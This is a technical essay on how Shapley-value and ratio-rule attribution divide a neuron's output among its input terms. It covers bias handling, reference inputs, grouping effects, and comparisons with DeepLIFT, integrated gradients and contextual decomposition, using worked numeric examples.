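The theorem shows that the Shapley value is the only answer that satisfies certain axioms for a certain game. Other axioms can lead to a different rule by equally sound mathematics, so the theorem doesn't support Li and Cui's stronger claim that the Shapley value is "the only correct answer in theory" for an input's contribution to a neuron's output.

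*Three methods to share joint costs or surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1999) shows this for customers who want different amounts of various goods and share the cost of producing them. A neuron resembles the case in which the goods are all alike and the cost depends only on the total amount. For that case, one of the paper's axioms requires everyone to pay the same price per unit (average cost pricing), which in a neuron is the ratio rule. Another axiom, demand monotonicity, requires that nobody pays less by demanding more. Together with a requirement that the units of measurement make no difference, it leads to rules that take a weighted average over the orders in which customers can join. Symmetry then makes the weights equal, which gives the Shapley value.

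These two axioms conflict at a single neuron. Sundararajan and Najmi take the cube of a sum with terms 5 and 1, which is 216. The permutation-averaged rule divides this into 170 and 46, while dividing in proportion to the terms gives 180 and 36. They find the proportional result "a bit more principled". But the proportional rule breaks monotonicity, even for tanh. With terms 2 and -1, it gives the first term a share of 1.523. Raising that term to 3 increases the unit's output but lowers the term's share to 1.446. Under the permutation-averaged rule, the share rises from 1.244 to 1.360.

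Monotonicity is a better argument than proportionality. For a single neuron, the proportionality axiom just restates the ratio rule, so it gives no independent reason to adopt that rule. A reader would expect any explanation to satisfy monotonicity, which requires that a stronger push in one direction not get less credit when the function never decreases. Still, this is a reason to prefer one rule, and someone who cares more about constant credit per unit has made no mathematical mistake.

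### Partial sums that never occur

The other objection is that the game relies on hypothetical partial sums. For a given input, the network passes only the full sum through f, and some partial sums may never arise on any input.

Suppose a tanh unit has the terms 10, -10 and 1, and that the first two always cancel because they come from the same source. When the network runs, only the third term affects the output, which is tanh(1) = 0.762. But the permutation-averaged rule gives the three terms shares of 1.127, -0.873 and 0.508. The third term gets only two thirds of the 0.762 because, in a third of the orderings, it is added when exactly one of the large terms is present and tanh is almost flat.

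Sundararajan and Najmi raise the same concern about whole models. When the baseline is a black image, adding pixels in every possible order creates partly blacked-out images that no camera would produce. A path that brightens all the pixels together passes only through dimmer versions of the picture.

One reply is that a unit is much simpler than a whole model. A network's response to a strange patchwork may be an accident of training, but f is a known function, and the unit would output tanh(10) if its sum were 10, whether or not that ever happens. The shares correctly describe how the unit would respond to its terms in every combination. Those combinations matter to a researcher who plans to switch off parts of the network, since this could remove one of the two large terms and leave the other, but they matter much less to someone who only wants to know what drives the unit in normal use.

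Another reply is to change the game so that it stays close to real data. Instead of setting the absent terms to zero, we can average the output over the cases in the data where the present terms have their actual values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can give shares to inputs the function doesn't use. In one of their examples, the function is y², so x has no effect on it. In a rare case x and y are both 5, while otherwise x is 1 and y is 1 or 2. The output in the rare case is 25, and the average is about 2.5. x receives half of the difference, 11.25, because knowing that x is 5 reveals that y is 5 too. They saw the same effect in a linear model predicting the progress of diabetes, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used three of the ten available features, but the other seven still received non-zero shares. With a fixed baseline, those seven received zero.

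This method would work especially badly for neurons, because their terms are continuous numbers that seldom repeat exactly. If no term's value occurs twice in the data, knowing any one term identifies the input and therefore the output. The first term in each ordering then receives the whole difference between the output and its average, so averaging over the orderings gives every term an equal share, whatever its size. Counting nearby values as matches avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the shares changed with how near the values had to be, and they had no clear way to choose the distance.

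## How do the bias, the baseline and the grouping of terms change the shares?

The permutation-averaged rule can give different shares for the same unit, because it needs a list of terms and a baseline state in which all of them are absent, and the formula determines neither. The researcher has to decide whether to include the bias in the list, what "absent" means, and which quantities to add together before averaging.

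### Is the bias one of the terms?

The bias is awkward because it is present whatever the input. Murdoch and colleagues saw an improvement when they put it first in every ordering, but they give no figure. A bias b then gets a share of f(b) - f(0), whatever the other terms are. Any other term y gets the average over all orderings of f(b + P + y) - f(b + P), where P is the sum of the non-bias terms before it. The non-bias terms therefore get the same shares as they would in a unit with no bias and the function f(b + z). Putting the bias first just moves their starting point on the curve of f from 0 to b.

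DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, gives the bias no share because it explains how a unit's output differs from its output on a reference input, and the bias is the same for both inputs. If all the other terms are zero on the reference input, the starting point is again b. Averaging over orderings from that point gives those terms the same shares as when the bias comes first. The only difference is whether f(b) - f(0) is listed as the bias's share.

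Jumelet and colleagues treat the bias as an ordinary term and average over all orderings. They object that a bias fixed in first place gets too large a share, because the size of the other terms has no effect on it. For example, a bias of 1 in a tanh unit gets 0.762 if it comes first. If the only other term is 5, averaging over both orderings halves this to 0.381, because the bias adds almost nothing after the 5. But if the other term is -0.5, the share rises to 0.843, because in one ordering the bias moves the sum from -0.5 to 0.5, where tanh is steepest. For tanh and the sigmoid, a positive bias b adds more after a partial sum P than it does in first place only if P lies between -b and 0. The objection is therefore strongest for units whose other terms are large.

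The ReLU unit of Li and Cui, with terms -1, 4 and -3 and a bias of -1, shows how the choice affects the other shares:

| Treatment of the bias | Share of -1 | Share of 4 | Share of -3 | Share of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in every ordering | -1/6 | 4/3 | -7/6 | 0 |
| Ordinary term, all orderings | -1/4 | 7/4 | -5/4 | -1/4 |
| Split equally among the terms | -1/3 | 5/3 | -4/3 | none |

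The second row has four players. For the 4, the set of earlier terms has a weight of 1/4 if it is empty, 1/12 if it has one or two members, and 1/4 if it has all three. On its own, the 4 now brings the output to 4 instead of 3, because the bias hasn't been added yet. After one other term, it adds 3, 3 or 1, depending on the term. After two, it adds 2 if they are the -1 and the bias, and otherwise nothing. After all three, it adds nothing. Its share is 4/4 + 7/12 + 2/12 = 7/4.

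A bias often acts as a threshold, and then always adding it first gives very different shares from permuting it with the inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues use the example of a ReLU unit with one input and a bias of -10. If the input term is 9, the unit outputs 0. Adding the bias first gives both the input and the bias a share of 0. Averaging over both orderings gives the input 4.5 and the bias -4.5, because one ordering adds the 9 before the bias. If the input term is 11, the unit outputs 1. Adding the bias first gives the input 1 and the bias 0, while averaging gives the input 6 and the bias -5.

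The third row of the table follows another idea from Li and Cui. In their worked example the bias is present from the start, but in their approximate formula for the shares they add b/n to each of the n terms. They argue that if the bias is far larger than every term, no single term makes much difference, so all the terms should get about the same share. This is hard to accept. A ReLU unit with a bias of 10 and terms 1 and 0 outputs 11, and would output 10 without either term. Splitting the bias equally gives the terms shares of 6 and 5, so the zero term gets nearly half of the output.

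Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, avoid that result by splitting the bias in proportion to the absolute size of each part, so a part that is zero gets none of it. The term of 1 in the last example would still get the whole bias. They made the change after an extension of contextual decomposition did badly on a large image-recognition network, and found that it made the heat maps less noisy. On smaller networks for film reviews and handwritten digits, this change and another made at the same time had little effect. Less noisy heat maps are a reason to prefer a method for display, but only weak evidence that its shares are more accurate.

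### How much did the bias matter in practice?

The best evidence comes from Jumelet and colleagues, who learned how much the choice mattered only after reviewers had read their paper. They then published both sets of results. They were studying how an LSTM language model chooses between singular and plural verbs, and they suspected that the biases favoured the singular. To check, they kept only part of the model's score and counted how often that part favoured the correct verb. The figures for their simplest sentences are as follows:

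| Part of the score kept | Subject of the sentence | Correct, bias first | Correct, all orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due to the subject | singular | 100% | 73.3% |
| Due to the subject | plural | 100% | 100% |
| Due to the subject, without bias interactions | singular | 7.7% | 69.7% |
| Due to the subject, without bias interactions | plural | 65.7% | 100% |
| Due to the biases in the gates | singular | 100% | 97.3% |
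| Due to the biases in the gates | plural | 7.3% | 32.7% |

Singular verbs depend more on the biases than plural verbs do, whether the bias comes first or all orderings are used. This supports the conclusion of Jumelet and colleagues that the singular is the model's default. But the strength of the effect differs greatly between the two methods. Without the bias interactions, the remaining score favours the wrong, plural verb in 92% of the singular sentences if the bias comes first, but in only 30% with all orderings. Their description of this condition, "a strong preference towards plural verbs", fits the 92% figure much better than the 30% figure.

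The treatment of the bias also changed the results for pronouns. In sentences about two women, the part of the score due to the subject favoured "he" over "she" in 50.0% of cases when the bias came first, and in 77.2% when the shares were averaged over all orderings. The biases alone favoured "he" every time under both treatments. The direction of a finding can therefore stay the same, but a percentage means little unless we know how the researchers treated the bias.

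Both treatments of the bias are reasonable. Leaving it in place makes sense when measuring the effect of the words, because the network never runs without it. Jumelet and colleagues wanted to know how much of a decision the network's weights determined in advance, so they needed a share for the bias that was comparable with the other shares. Treating the bias like the other terms provides one, but it relies on partial sums that no input can produce.

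### Who receives the sigmoid's 0.5?

The shares of a sigmoid's terms leave out the 0.5 that it outputs at zero, but contextual decomposition has to put it somewhere, because its parts must add up to the whole state of the network. With terms 2 and -0.5 and no bias, the output is 0.818, and these are the options:

| Recipient of the 0.5 | Part of 2 | Part of -0.5 | Separate part |
|---|---|---|---|
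| Nobody, or the bias | 0.410 | -0.093 | 0.5 |
| The 2 | 0.910 | -0.093 | none |
| The -0.5 | 0.410 | 0.407 | none |
| Both equally | 0.660 | 0.157 | none |

In the third row, a term that lowered the output gets almost as much positive credit as the term that raised it. Only the first row keeps the sign and size of each term's effect.

The formula in the paper by Murdoch and colleagues doesn't specify this, but their code does. A copy in INK Lab @ USC's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), which carries Murdoch's 2018 copyright notice, gives the bias all of f(b), including the 0.5, and divides the rest between the phrase and the remainder.

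The choice of which term receives the sigmoid's value at zero, 0.5, matters more in an LSTM than in a single unit because the forget gate, a sigmoid, multiplies the memory at every step. Murdoch and colleagues credit the phrase with its own memory multiplied by the parts of the gate that come from the phrase and the bias. They credit the remainder with the phrase's memory multiplied by the remainder's part of the gate. Suppose the gate has the terms above at three steps in a row, with 2 from the phrase and -0.5 from the remainder. If the bias receives the 0.5, the phrase keeps 91% of its memory at each step and 75% after three. If the remainder receives it, the phrase keeps 41% at each step and 7% after three. The gate itself lets through 55% over the three steps. Jumelet and colleagues also credit the phrase with its memory multiplied by the remainder's part of the gate, so the phrase keeps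 55% whichever term receives the 0.5.

diagnnose, a software library by Jumelet and Hupkes, leaves the decision to a setting called "baseline_partition". The library first computes the Shapley shares, then adds f(0) to whichever part the setting names. The biases of the network's layers go to the same part. By default this is the first part on the list. When the library follows every word separately, it reserves the first place for a part that belongs to no word. When it follows one word against all the others, the stable version gives f(0) and the biases to the others, while the latest version sets up a separate part for them. Anyone who writes their own list needs to know this, because a list containing only words would credit the first word with every bias and every 0.5 in the network.

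### Reference inputs other than zero

Zero isn't always the right meaning of "absent". Suppose each term yi has a reference value ri, and let R be the sum of these values and the bias. When a term joins, it moves from its reference value to its actual value, so it changes the sum by di = yi - ri. The share of yk is then the average, over all orderings, of

f(R + D + dk) - f(R + D),

where D is the sum of the changes made by earlier terms. This is the original rule with differences in place of terms and R as the starting point. The shares sum to f(R + d1 + ... + dn) - f(R), which is the actual output minus the reference output.

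Changing the reference can reverse the sign of a share. With terms 2 and -0.5, tanh and a reference of zero, the 2 gets 1.166 and the -0.5 gets -0.260. Suppose instead that the reference is each term's usual value, 3 for the first and -0.5 for the second. The reference output is then tanh(2.5) = 0.987, and the actual output is 0.905. The 2 now gets -0.082 because it is lower than usual, and the -0.5 gets nothing because it is the same as usual. Both results are correct, since the first compares each term with having no term and the second compares it with its usual value.

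In DeepLIFT, the researcher chooses a reference input and runs the network on it to get each unit's reference value. If a sigmoid outputs 0.5 on the reference input, 0.5 becomes the reference value for that input to the next layer, so only departures from 0.5 need an explanation.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used all zeros, because that is the background of the images. DNA is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, none of which means "nothing", so they used the background frequency of each letter, or shuffled each sequence several times and averaged the results over the shuffled versions. Murdoch and colleagues compared their method on text with integrated gradients, which also needs a reference. After a lot of experimentation and advice from the creators of integrated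 gradients, they settled on a sequence of full stops.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values*, point out that no theory had established whether a baseline value removes all the information an input carries. Setting a term to zero removes it from a single unit's sum, but may not remove the information, because an earlier neuron's output of zero can also be informative. For example, if a tanh neuron usually outputs -1, an output of 0 is unusual, but a baseline of zero would give that output no share.

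### Merging terms changes the other shares

The last choice is which quantities count as separate players. In the ReLU example with the bias first, the 4 has a share of 4/3. If we merge the -1 and the -3 into a single term of -4, the pre-activation and the output stay the same, but only two orderings remain. The 4 raises the output by 3 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its share rises to 3/2. The merged term gets -3/2, although its two parts totalled -4/3.

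The number of players matters because the Shapley value splits each joint effect equally among the players involved. When the -1 and the -3 are merged, the 4 still gets half of its joint effect with each of them. But the joint effect of all three terms, which is 1, now involves two players instead of three, so the 4 gets 1/2 of it instead of 1/3, which accounts for the whole difference of 1/6. In general, merging some terms changes another term's share only through joint effects that involve it and at least two of the merged terms. Under the ratio rule, merging doesn't change the other terms' shares, because a merged term always gets the sum of what its parts would get.

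The grouping of terms affects the scores in contextual decomposition. The formulas of Murdoch and colleagues treat the current word as its own term, but their code adds it to the earlier part of the phrase if it belongs to the phrase, and to the remainder if it doesn't, before any averaging. Jumelet and colleagues merge it in the same way. Suppose a tanh unit has no bias and receives 1 from the earlier part of the phrase, 1 from the current word, which is also in the phrase, and -1 from the remainder. The phrase gets a total of 1.337 under the published formula, which has three separate terms, and 1.244 under the code, which has two.

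Merging is reasonable when the parts only make sense together. A reader who asks about the phrase "not worth the time" probably doesn't care what the unit would do with "not" alone. But when each score comes from a different grouping, the scores need not add up to the unit's output. Suppose a unit outputs 1 if three words are all present, and otherwise 0. If the words are three separate players, each gets 1/3. If we take each word in turn and merge the other two, each word gets 1/2, and the three scores sum to 1.5 instead of 1. diagnnose's *attribute* documentation describes both approaches. Following one word against the rest requires a separate run for each word, while following all the words at once quickly becomes infeasible beyond ten words.

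In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang use "attribution conflict" for a difference between a group's share and the sum of its members' shares. They note that attribution methods take the grouping as given, with no theory of how to choose it. Shapley's uniqueness theorem narrows the choice of rule once we have fixed the players and the baseline, but it is no use for choosing them. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the theorem is "meaningless" because different ways of setting up the game give such different results, but this is too strong, since the theorem still narrows the choice within each setup.

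Software usually leaves these decisions to the user. Captum, a library for interpreting neural networks, adds features one at a time to a baseline that the user supplies, and a mask can group features so that they enter together. One tool in SHAP, another library, computes the Owen value, a compromise in which the members of a group keep separate shares but stay next to each other in every ordering. In the ReLU example, grouping the -1 and the -3 excludes the two orderings in which the 4 comes between them. Averaging over the other four gives -1/4 to the -1, 3/2 to the 4 and -5/4 to the -3. The 4 has the same share as when the other two were merged, and the group's -3/2 is now divided between its members.

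Splitting a term also changes the shares, which is a problem when the split has no meaning. Suppose the 4 comes from one earlier neuron, and we replace that neuron with two identical copies, each with half the weight. The network still computes the same output, but the copies get 7/12 each, or 7/6 together, whereas the single neuron got 4/3.

Splitting a bias in two can also change the shares. The LSTMs that Murdoch's code handles store each gate's bias as two numbers, which the code adds together before dividing anything. In a tanh unit with a term of 1 and a total bias of 2, the term gets 0.396 if the bias counts as one ordinary player, and 0.332 if it counts as two players of 1 each. If the whole bias always comes first, the term gets 0.031 either way.

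## How do simpler rules divide the same output, and when do the answers differ?

Averaging over orderings can take 2^n values of f for a unit with n terms. Several simpler rules need far fewer. For a tanh unit with terms 2 and -0.5, whose output is 0.905, they give these shares:

| Rule | Share of 2 | Share of -0.5 | Sum | Work for n terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.361 | -0.090 | 0.271 | one slope of f |
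| Each term alone | 0.964 | -0.462 | 0.502 | n + 1 values of f |
| Leave-one-out | 1.367 | -0.059 | 1.308 | n + 1 values of f |
| Ratio rule | 1.207 | -0.302 | 0.905 | 2 values of f |
| Permutation-averaged rule | 1.166 | -0.260 | 0.905 | up to 2^n values of f |

Gradient times input multiplies each term by the slope of f at the full sum. This treats f as a straight line with that slope from zero to the full sum. When the sum is 1.5, the slope of tanh is only 0.181, but tanh is much steeper near zero, so the shares add up to less than a third of the output.

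Leave-one-out gives each term the amount the output would change if only that term were missing, f(S) - f(S - y), which is its marginal difference when it comes last. Both terms therefore receive the whole joint effect of 0.403, so the sum is too large. Giving each term only the effect it has alone omits the joint effect, so the sum is too small. With two terms, the permutation-averaged share is halfway between these two values, so each term receives half the joint effect and the sum includes it once.

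In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) expressed fourteen methods as different ways of allocating the effects of single inputs and the joint effects of several inputs. They argue that a joint effect should be divided only among the inputs that take part in it, and that the shares should add up to the whole effect. Leave-one-out fails to meet these principles because it allocates each joint effect several times, and gradient times input fails because it ignores joint effects. The Shapley value and the ratio rule both satisfy the principles, so the principles don't help in choosing between them.

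Gradient times input and leave-one-out can also miss an input's effect entirely. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays flat. If both inputs are 1, the slope is zero and removing either input alone doesn't change the output, so both rules give each input a share of zero, even though removing both inputs would lower the output by 1. The ratio rule and the permutation-averaged rule give each input 1/2.

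Another fault of gradient times input is that its scores jump at thresholds. A ReLU unit with a bias of -10 outputs 0 if its only input term is 9.99, and 0.01 if the term is 10.01. In the first case, gradient times input gives the term 0. In the second, it gives 10.01 to the term and -10 to the bias, so an increase of 0.02 in the term raises its score by 10.01. With the bias included in the baseline, the ratio rule gives the term 0 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

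### One rule with several names

The ratio rule gives term yi the share yi × (f(S) - f(0))/S. The fraction is the average slope of f between 0 and S, which is 0.603 in the example. If S is zero, the fraction is undefined, and the rule uses the slope of f at zero instead.

Researchers have arrived at this rule by at least three routes. Shrikumar and colleagues call it the Rescale rule in their method, DeepLIFT. They define a multiplier for each connection as the share divided by the change in the input. Multipliers combine like slopes in ordinary training, where they are multiplied along each path through the network and the paths are added up, so one backward pass gives scores for every input. The ratio rule suits this scheme because all the terms of a unit have the same multiplier. Under the permutation-averaged rule the multipliers differ, 0.583 for the term 2 and 0.521 for the term -0.5,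 so each connection into a unit needs its own.

The second route is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back layer by layer. Each unit divides what it receives among its terms in proportion to their values. For a single unit, the amount to divide is f(S), so a term yi gets yi f(S)/S. In practice, adding a small number ε to the denominator prevents division by zero. Without ε, relevance propagation gives the same answer as the ratio rule whenever f(0) is zero, as it is for tanh and ReLU. The two rules differ for the sigmoid because relevance propagation also divides the 0.5 that the unit outputs at zero. With terms 2 and -0.5, relevance propagation gives 1.090 and -0.273, whereas the ratio rule gives 0.423 and -0.106.

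Relevance propagation also counts the bias as part of S, while DeepLIFT puts it in the baseline. With the bias in S, f(S)/S for a ReLU unit is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, which is the slope of ReLU. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) therefore lists relevance propagation in ReLU networks as equivalent to gradient times input, a result it credits to earlier work. Relevance propagation shares the threshold fault described above, which DeepLIFT avoids by leaving the bias out of S.

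The third route is integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017. It scales all the inputs up together from the baseline to their actual values and averages the slope along the way. For a single unit with a zero baseline, the sum is tS when the terms have reached a fraction t of their full size. Every term meets the same slope, f'(tS), because the unit depends only on the sum. The share of yi is therefore

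yi × ∫ f'(tS) dt = yi × (f(S) - f(0))/S,

where t runs from 0 to 1. Deng and colleagues prove the same equality for a single layer, and describe Rescale as integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. In a deeper network the two methods can give different results, because a straight line between two inputs usually becomes a curve in the later layers.

Integrated gradients corresponds to the Aumann-Shapley value in economics, which connects the ratio rule to averaging over orderings. Suppose we cut every term into equal pieces and treat each piece as a separate player. If we cut the 2 into two 1s and the -0.5 into two -0.25s, the permutation-averaged rule gives the two 1s a total of 1.186, compared with 1.166 for the uncut 2. As the pieces become smaller, the total approaches 1.207, the ratio rule's share. In a random ordering of very many tiny pieces, the pieces added so far are almost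 always a scaled-down copy of the full set, so the partial sums move smoothly from 0 to S. The ratio rule therefore uses only partial sums in that range, while the permutation-averaged rule in this example also uses -0.5 and 2, which fall outside it.

### When do the ratio and averaged shares agree?

For a straight line, f(s) = bs + c, the permutation average and the ratio rule both give each term yk its own effect, byk. They also agree for a quadratic, f(s) = as² + bs + c. Adding yk to terms that sum to P changes f by 2aPyk + ayk² + byk. In a random ordering, each other term is equally likely to come before or after yk, so the average of P is (S - yk)/2, where S is the sum of all the terms. The average change is therefore yk(aS + b). The ratio rule gives yk(aS² + bS)/S, which simplifies to the same expression.

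The agreement ends with the cube. For f(s) = s³ and two terms, the shares of y1 are

permutation-averaged: y1³ + (3/2)y1²y2 + (3/2)y1y2²

ratio: y1³ + 2y1²y2 + y1y2².

Subtracting the ratio rule's share for y1 from the permutation-averaged rule's share leaves y1y2(y2 - y1)/2. For y1 = 5 and y2 = 1, the shares are 180 and 170, so the difference is -10. The permutation-averaged rule splits the joint effect 3y1²y2 in the expansion of (y1 + y2)³ equally, because two terms are involved. The ratio rule gives two thirds of it to y1, because y1 appears twice in the product and y2 once. Deng and colleagues show that the Shapley value divides every such product equally among the inputs involved, while integrated gradients and Rescale divide it in proportion to each input's power.

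For any f and two different terms, some algebra gives

averaged share of y1 - ratio share of y1 = (y1 - y2)/2 × (A - B),

where A is the average slope of f between y2 and y1, and B is its average slope between 0 and S. Both intervals have the same midpoint, S/2. On a parabola, any two intervals with the same midpoint have the same average slope, so the difference is zero.

Among smooth functions, only quadratics and straight lines have this property for all pairs of terms. The average slope between m - h and m + h is f'(m) + h²f'''(m)/6 plus smaller corrections. If it doesn't depend on h for any midpoint m, the third derivative f''' must be zero everywhere. So the two rules agree closely when the terms are small enough that f bends like a parabola over the range they cover, and can differ a lot when they aren't. For tanh:

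| Terms | Output | Ratio rule | Permutation-averaged rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and -0.05 | 0.149 | 0.1985 and -0.0496 | 0.1981 and -0.0492 |
| 2 and -0.5 | 0.905 | 1.207 and -0.302 | 1.166 and -0.260 |
| 100 and 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 and 0.091 | 0.500 and 0.500 |
| 100 and -99 | 0.762 | 76.2 and -75.4 | 1.38 and -0.62 |

In the last row, the average slope of tanh is 0.762 between 0 and 1 but about 0.01 between -99 and 100, because tanh is flat over nearly all of that interval. The ratio rule multiplies both 100 and -99 by the steeper slope, which gives shares dozens of times larger in magnitude than any output tanh can produce. These shares are also unstable. If the -99 becomes -99.5, the output falls to 0.462, yet the ratio rule raises the share of the 100 from 76.2 to 92.4. The permutation-averaged rule lowers that share from 1.38 to 1.23.

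Averaging does less well in the third row. Either term would saturate the unit by itself, so each gets half the output, and the shares no longer show that one term is ten times the other. This may satisfy someone who wants to know what would happen if either term were removed, but the ratio rule better shows where most of the input came from.

Saturation causes a problem for both rules when the unit is the last in the network. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a sigmoid output with inputs of 50 and 0, whose shares are 0.5 and 0. If both inputs are 100, the shares are 0.25 each. The first input's share halves even though the input doubles, because the output barely grows and is now divided between two inputs. They recommend dividing the final pre-activation instead, which needs no rule for the nonlinear function.

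Suppose a ReLU unit without a bias has a positive term p and a negative term -q. If p is larger, the ratio rule gives p and -q, and averaging gives p - q/2 and -q/2. If q is larger, the ratio rule gives zero to both, and averaging gives p/2 and -p/2. For each term, the two rules always differ by half the smaller of p and q. With terms 10 and -9.99, the ratio rule gives 10 and -9.99, but with 10 and -10.01 it gives 0 and 0. Averaging gives about 5 and -5 in both cases. So the ratio rule can also jump at a threshold when large terms nearly cancel and the baseline is exactly at the bend in the function.

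### Averaging over groups

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, which averages over the two orders of the positive and negative totals, is a compromise between the ratio rule and full averaging. If x is the baseline pre-activation, and D+ and D- are the two totals, the positive group gets

1/2 × [f(x + D+) - f(x)] + 1/2 × [f(x + D- + D+) - f(x + D-)],

and the negative group gets the same expression with D+ and D- exchanged. Each group then divides its amount in proportion to its terms. The rule therefore averages between the groups but uses the ratio rule within them. It needs only four values of f, however many terms there are.

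Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, generalise this to k groups. The rule computes the exact Shapley value of each group and then divides it in proportion to the members' terms. One group gives the ratio rule. Two groups split by sign give RevealCancel, and if every term has its own group the result is the permutation-averaged rule. The number of values of f grows as 2^k, so k sets how much work to spend. For the ReLU unit of Li and Cui, with terms -1, 4 and -3 and a bias of -1 that is always present, the shares are:

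| Groups | Share of -1 | Share of 4 | Share of -3 | Values of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (ratio rule) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Two, split by sign (RevealCancel) | -3/8 | 3/2 | -9/8 | 4 |
| Three (permutation-averaged rule) | -1/6 | 4/3 | -7/6 | 8 |

Two groups are enough here to show that the 4 would have switched the unit on. They give the 4 and the -3 close to their exact shares, but they give the -1 more than twice its exact share.

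The researcher also chooses how to group the terms. Chen and colleagues suggest that the threshold between the groups needn't be zero. A threshold of -2 would put the -1 in the same group as the 4, and the shares would be -1/3, 4/3 and -1. If all the terms have the same sign, splitting at zero leaves only one group, and RevealCancel becomes the ratio rule. In the tanh example, it would give 0.909 to the term 100 and 0.091 to the term 10, whereas full averaging gives 0.5 to each.

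Chen and colleagues use only one group when they explain a neural network with their own method, DeepSHAP. The method is named after the Shapley value, but it applies the ratio rule at the network's nonlinear functions.

### The minimum of two inputs

Shrikumar and colleagues motivated RevealCancel with a network that computes the smaller of two positive inputs. The network first calculates h = ReLU(i1 - i2), then outputs i1 - h. If i1 is 5 and i2 is 2, then h is 3 and the output is 2.

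The ratio rule divides h into 5 for i1 and -2 for i2. The output is i1 - h, so i1 gets 5 - 5 = 0 and i2, the smaller input, gets all the credit, 0 + 2 = 2. RevealCancel divides h into 4 and -1, so i1 gets 5 - 4 = 1 and i2 gets 0 + 1 = 1. If the input values are swapped, h is zero. The ratio rule then gives all the credit to i1, which is now the smaller input, and RevealCancel again gives 1 to each.

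Equal shares match the Shapley value of the whole network here, because either input alone would produce 0 and the output of 2 depends entirely on having both. Leave-one-out on the network also credits both inputs, but it gives each of them 2, for a total of 4. Integrated gradients gives the whole output to i2, the smaller input. As both inputs grow in proportion from zero, i2 stays smaller, so raising i1 slightly would never change the output.

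Shrikumar and colleagues call the ratio rule's answer misleading. Near the actual values, only changes in I2 affect the output, so the answer is correct for someone who wants to know which input to adjust. But it doesn't show that the network needs both inputs, which usually matters more to someone studying how the network combines evidence.

### DeepLIFT's tests

In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues compared the rules on two kinds of network. The first recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They scored each pixel for the digit in the image and for a different target digit, then erased the pixels with the largest difference between the two scores, up to a fifth of the image. With good scores, this should remove the strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 3, for example. They measured how far the erasures moved the network's output towards the target digit, using a thousand images of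 the original digit.

DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did better than the other backward-pass methods. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, so Shrikumar and colleagues concluded that saturation and thresholds seldom caused problems on these images. DeepLIFT did worse with the ratio rule than with RevealCancel, although the baseline was the same, so the improvement probably came from treating positive and negative terms separately.

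For the second test, the researchers made artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted short patterns to which two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind. A quarter of the sequences had patterns for both proteins, a quarter had only GATA1 patterns, a quarter had only TAL1 patterns, and a quarter had neither. They trained a network to predict whether a sequence contained GATA1 patterns, whether it contained TAL1 patterns, and whether it contained both. Because they had inserted the patterns themselves, they knew where high scores should appear.

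The question about both patterns resembles the minimum of two inputs, and the same fault appeared. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT with the ratio rule throughout the network sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less, even though the answer depended on it. Using RevealCancel in the layer that combined the evidence corrected this. Gradient times input also showed the threshold fault. Its scores rose suddenly once a stretch of DNA resembled the pattern closely enough, and it sometimes gave weak matches too much credit.

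In the two convolutional layers, however, the ratio rule gave less noisy scores than RevealCancel. A pattern detector with terms 3 and -5 doesn't fire, so the ratio rule gives both terms zero. RevealCancel gives them 1.5 and -1.5, which Shrikumar and colleagues think may be only noise. A cancelled term is more likely to be meaningful in the layer that combines evidence.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a visual comparison of scores from one small network, and the digit test suggested the opposite. The results show that the best rule can differ between layers, and the layers where averaging helps probably have to be found by experiment.

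### Dropping the average

Singh and colleagues started from the averaging of contextual decomposition when they extended it to image-recognition networks in 2018. Their method splits each quantity into a part due to a chosen patch of the image, β, and a remainder, γ. For a ReLU unit, averaging over the two orders gives the patch

1/2 × [ReLU(β) + ReLU(β + γ) - ReLU(γ)].

They replaced this with ReLU(β) and gave everything else, ReLU(β + γ) - ReLU(β), to the remainder. This is the fixed-order rule with the patch first. Hsu and colleagues later used the same rule for transformers.

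Singh and colleagues introduced the new rule because the averaged version gave unrealistically large scores to areas that should not have influenced the decision in VGG-16, a deep network for recognising objects in photographs. The new rule prevented this. They also changed how the bias is divided, but they show heat maps with each change separately and with both together, so it is clear that the change at ReLU reduced the extreme scores. However, they judged the results by eye on a few images.

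A likely explanation is that the patch's part, β, now behaves like a real state of the network. If every ReLU acts on β alone, β is computed much as it would be if the network received only the patch, except for how the bias is divided. Its size should then stay within the network's normal range. With averaging, β and γ can be large and opposite without either being a state the network could reach, and many layers may pass on or amplify such pairs.

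A drawback of the new rule is that, at each unit, it gives a score of zero to any patch that only suppresses activity. If β is -3 and γ is 4, the unit outputs 1, but it would output 4 without the patch. Averaging gives the patch a score of -1.5, while the new rule gives it ReLU(-3), which is zero.

Singh and colleagues also asked eleven graduate students to rank explanations of photograph classifications by how much they increased trust in the network. The students ranked the complete method's explanations above those of earlier methods. The complete method also arranges image patches in a hierarchy, so the ranking isn't evidence for the ReLU rule in particular. Trust is also a poor measure of whether shares are correct.

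Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, object to both versions for a different reason. They want a phrase's score not to depend on the rest of the sentence, so that comparing it with the scores of the phrase's parts shows what the combination adds. Averaging doesn't meet this requirement because its formula includes γ. The rule of Singh and colleagues doesn't meet it either, because γ affects how much of the bias the phrase receives.

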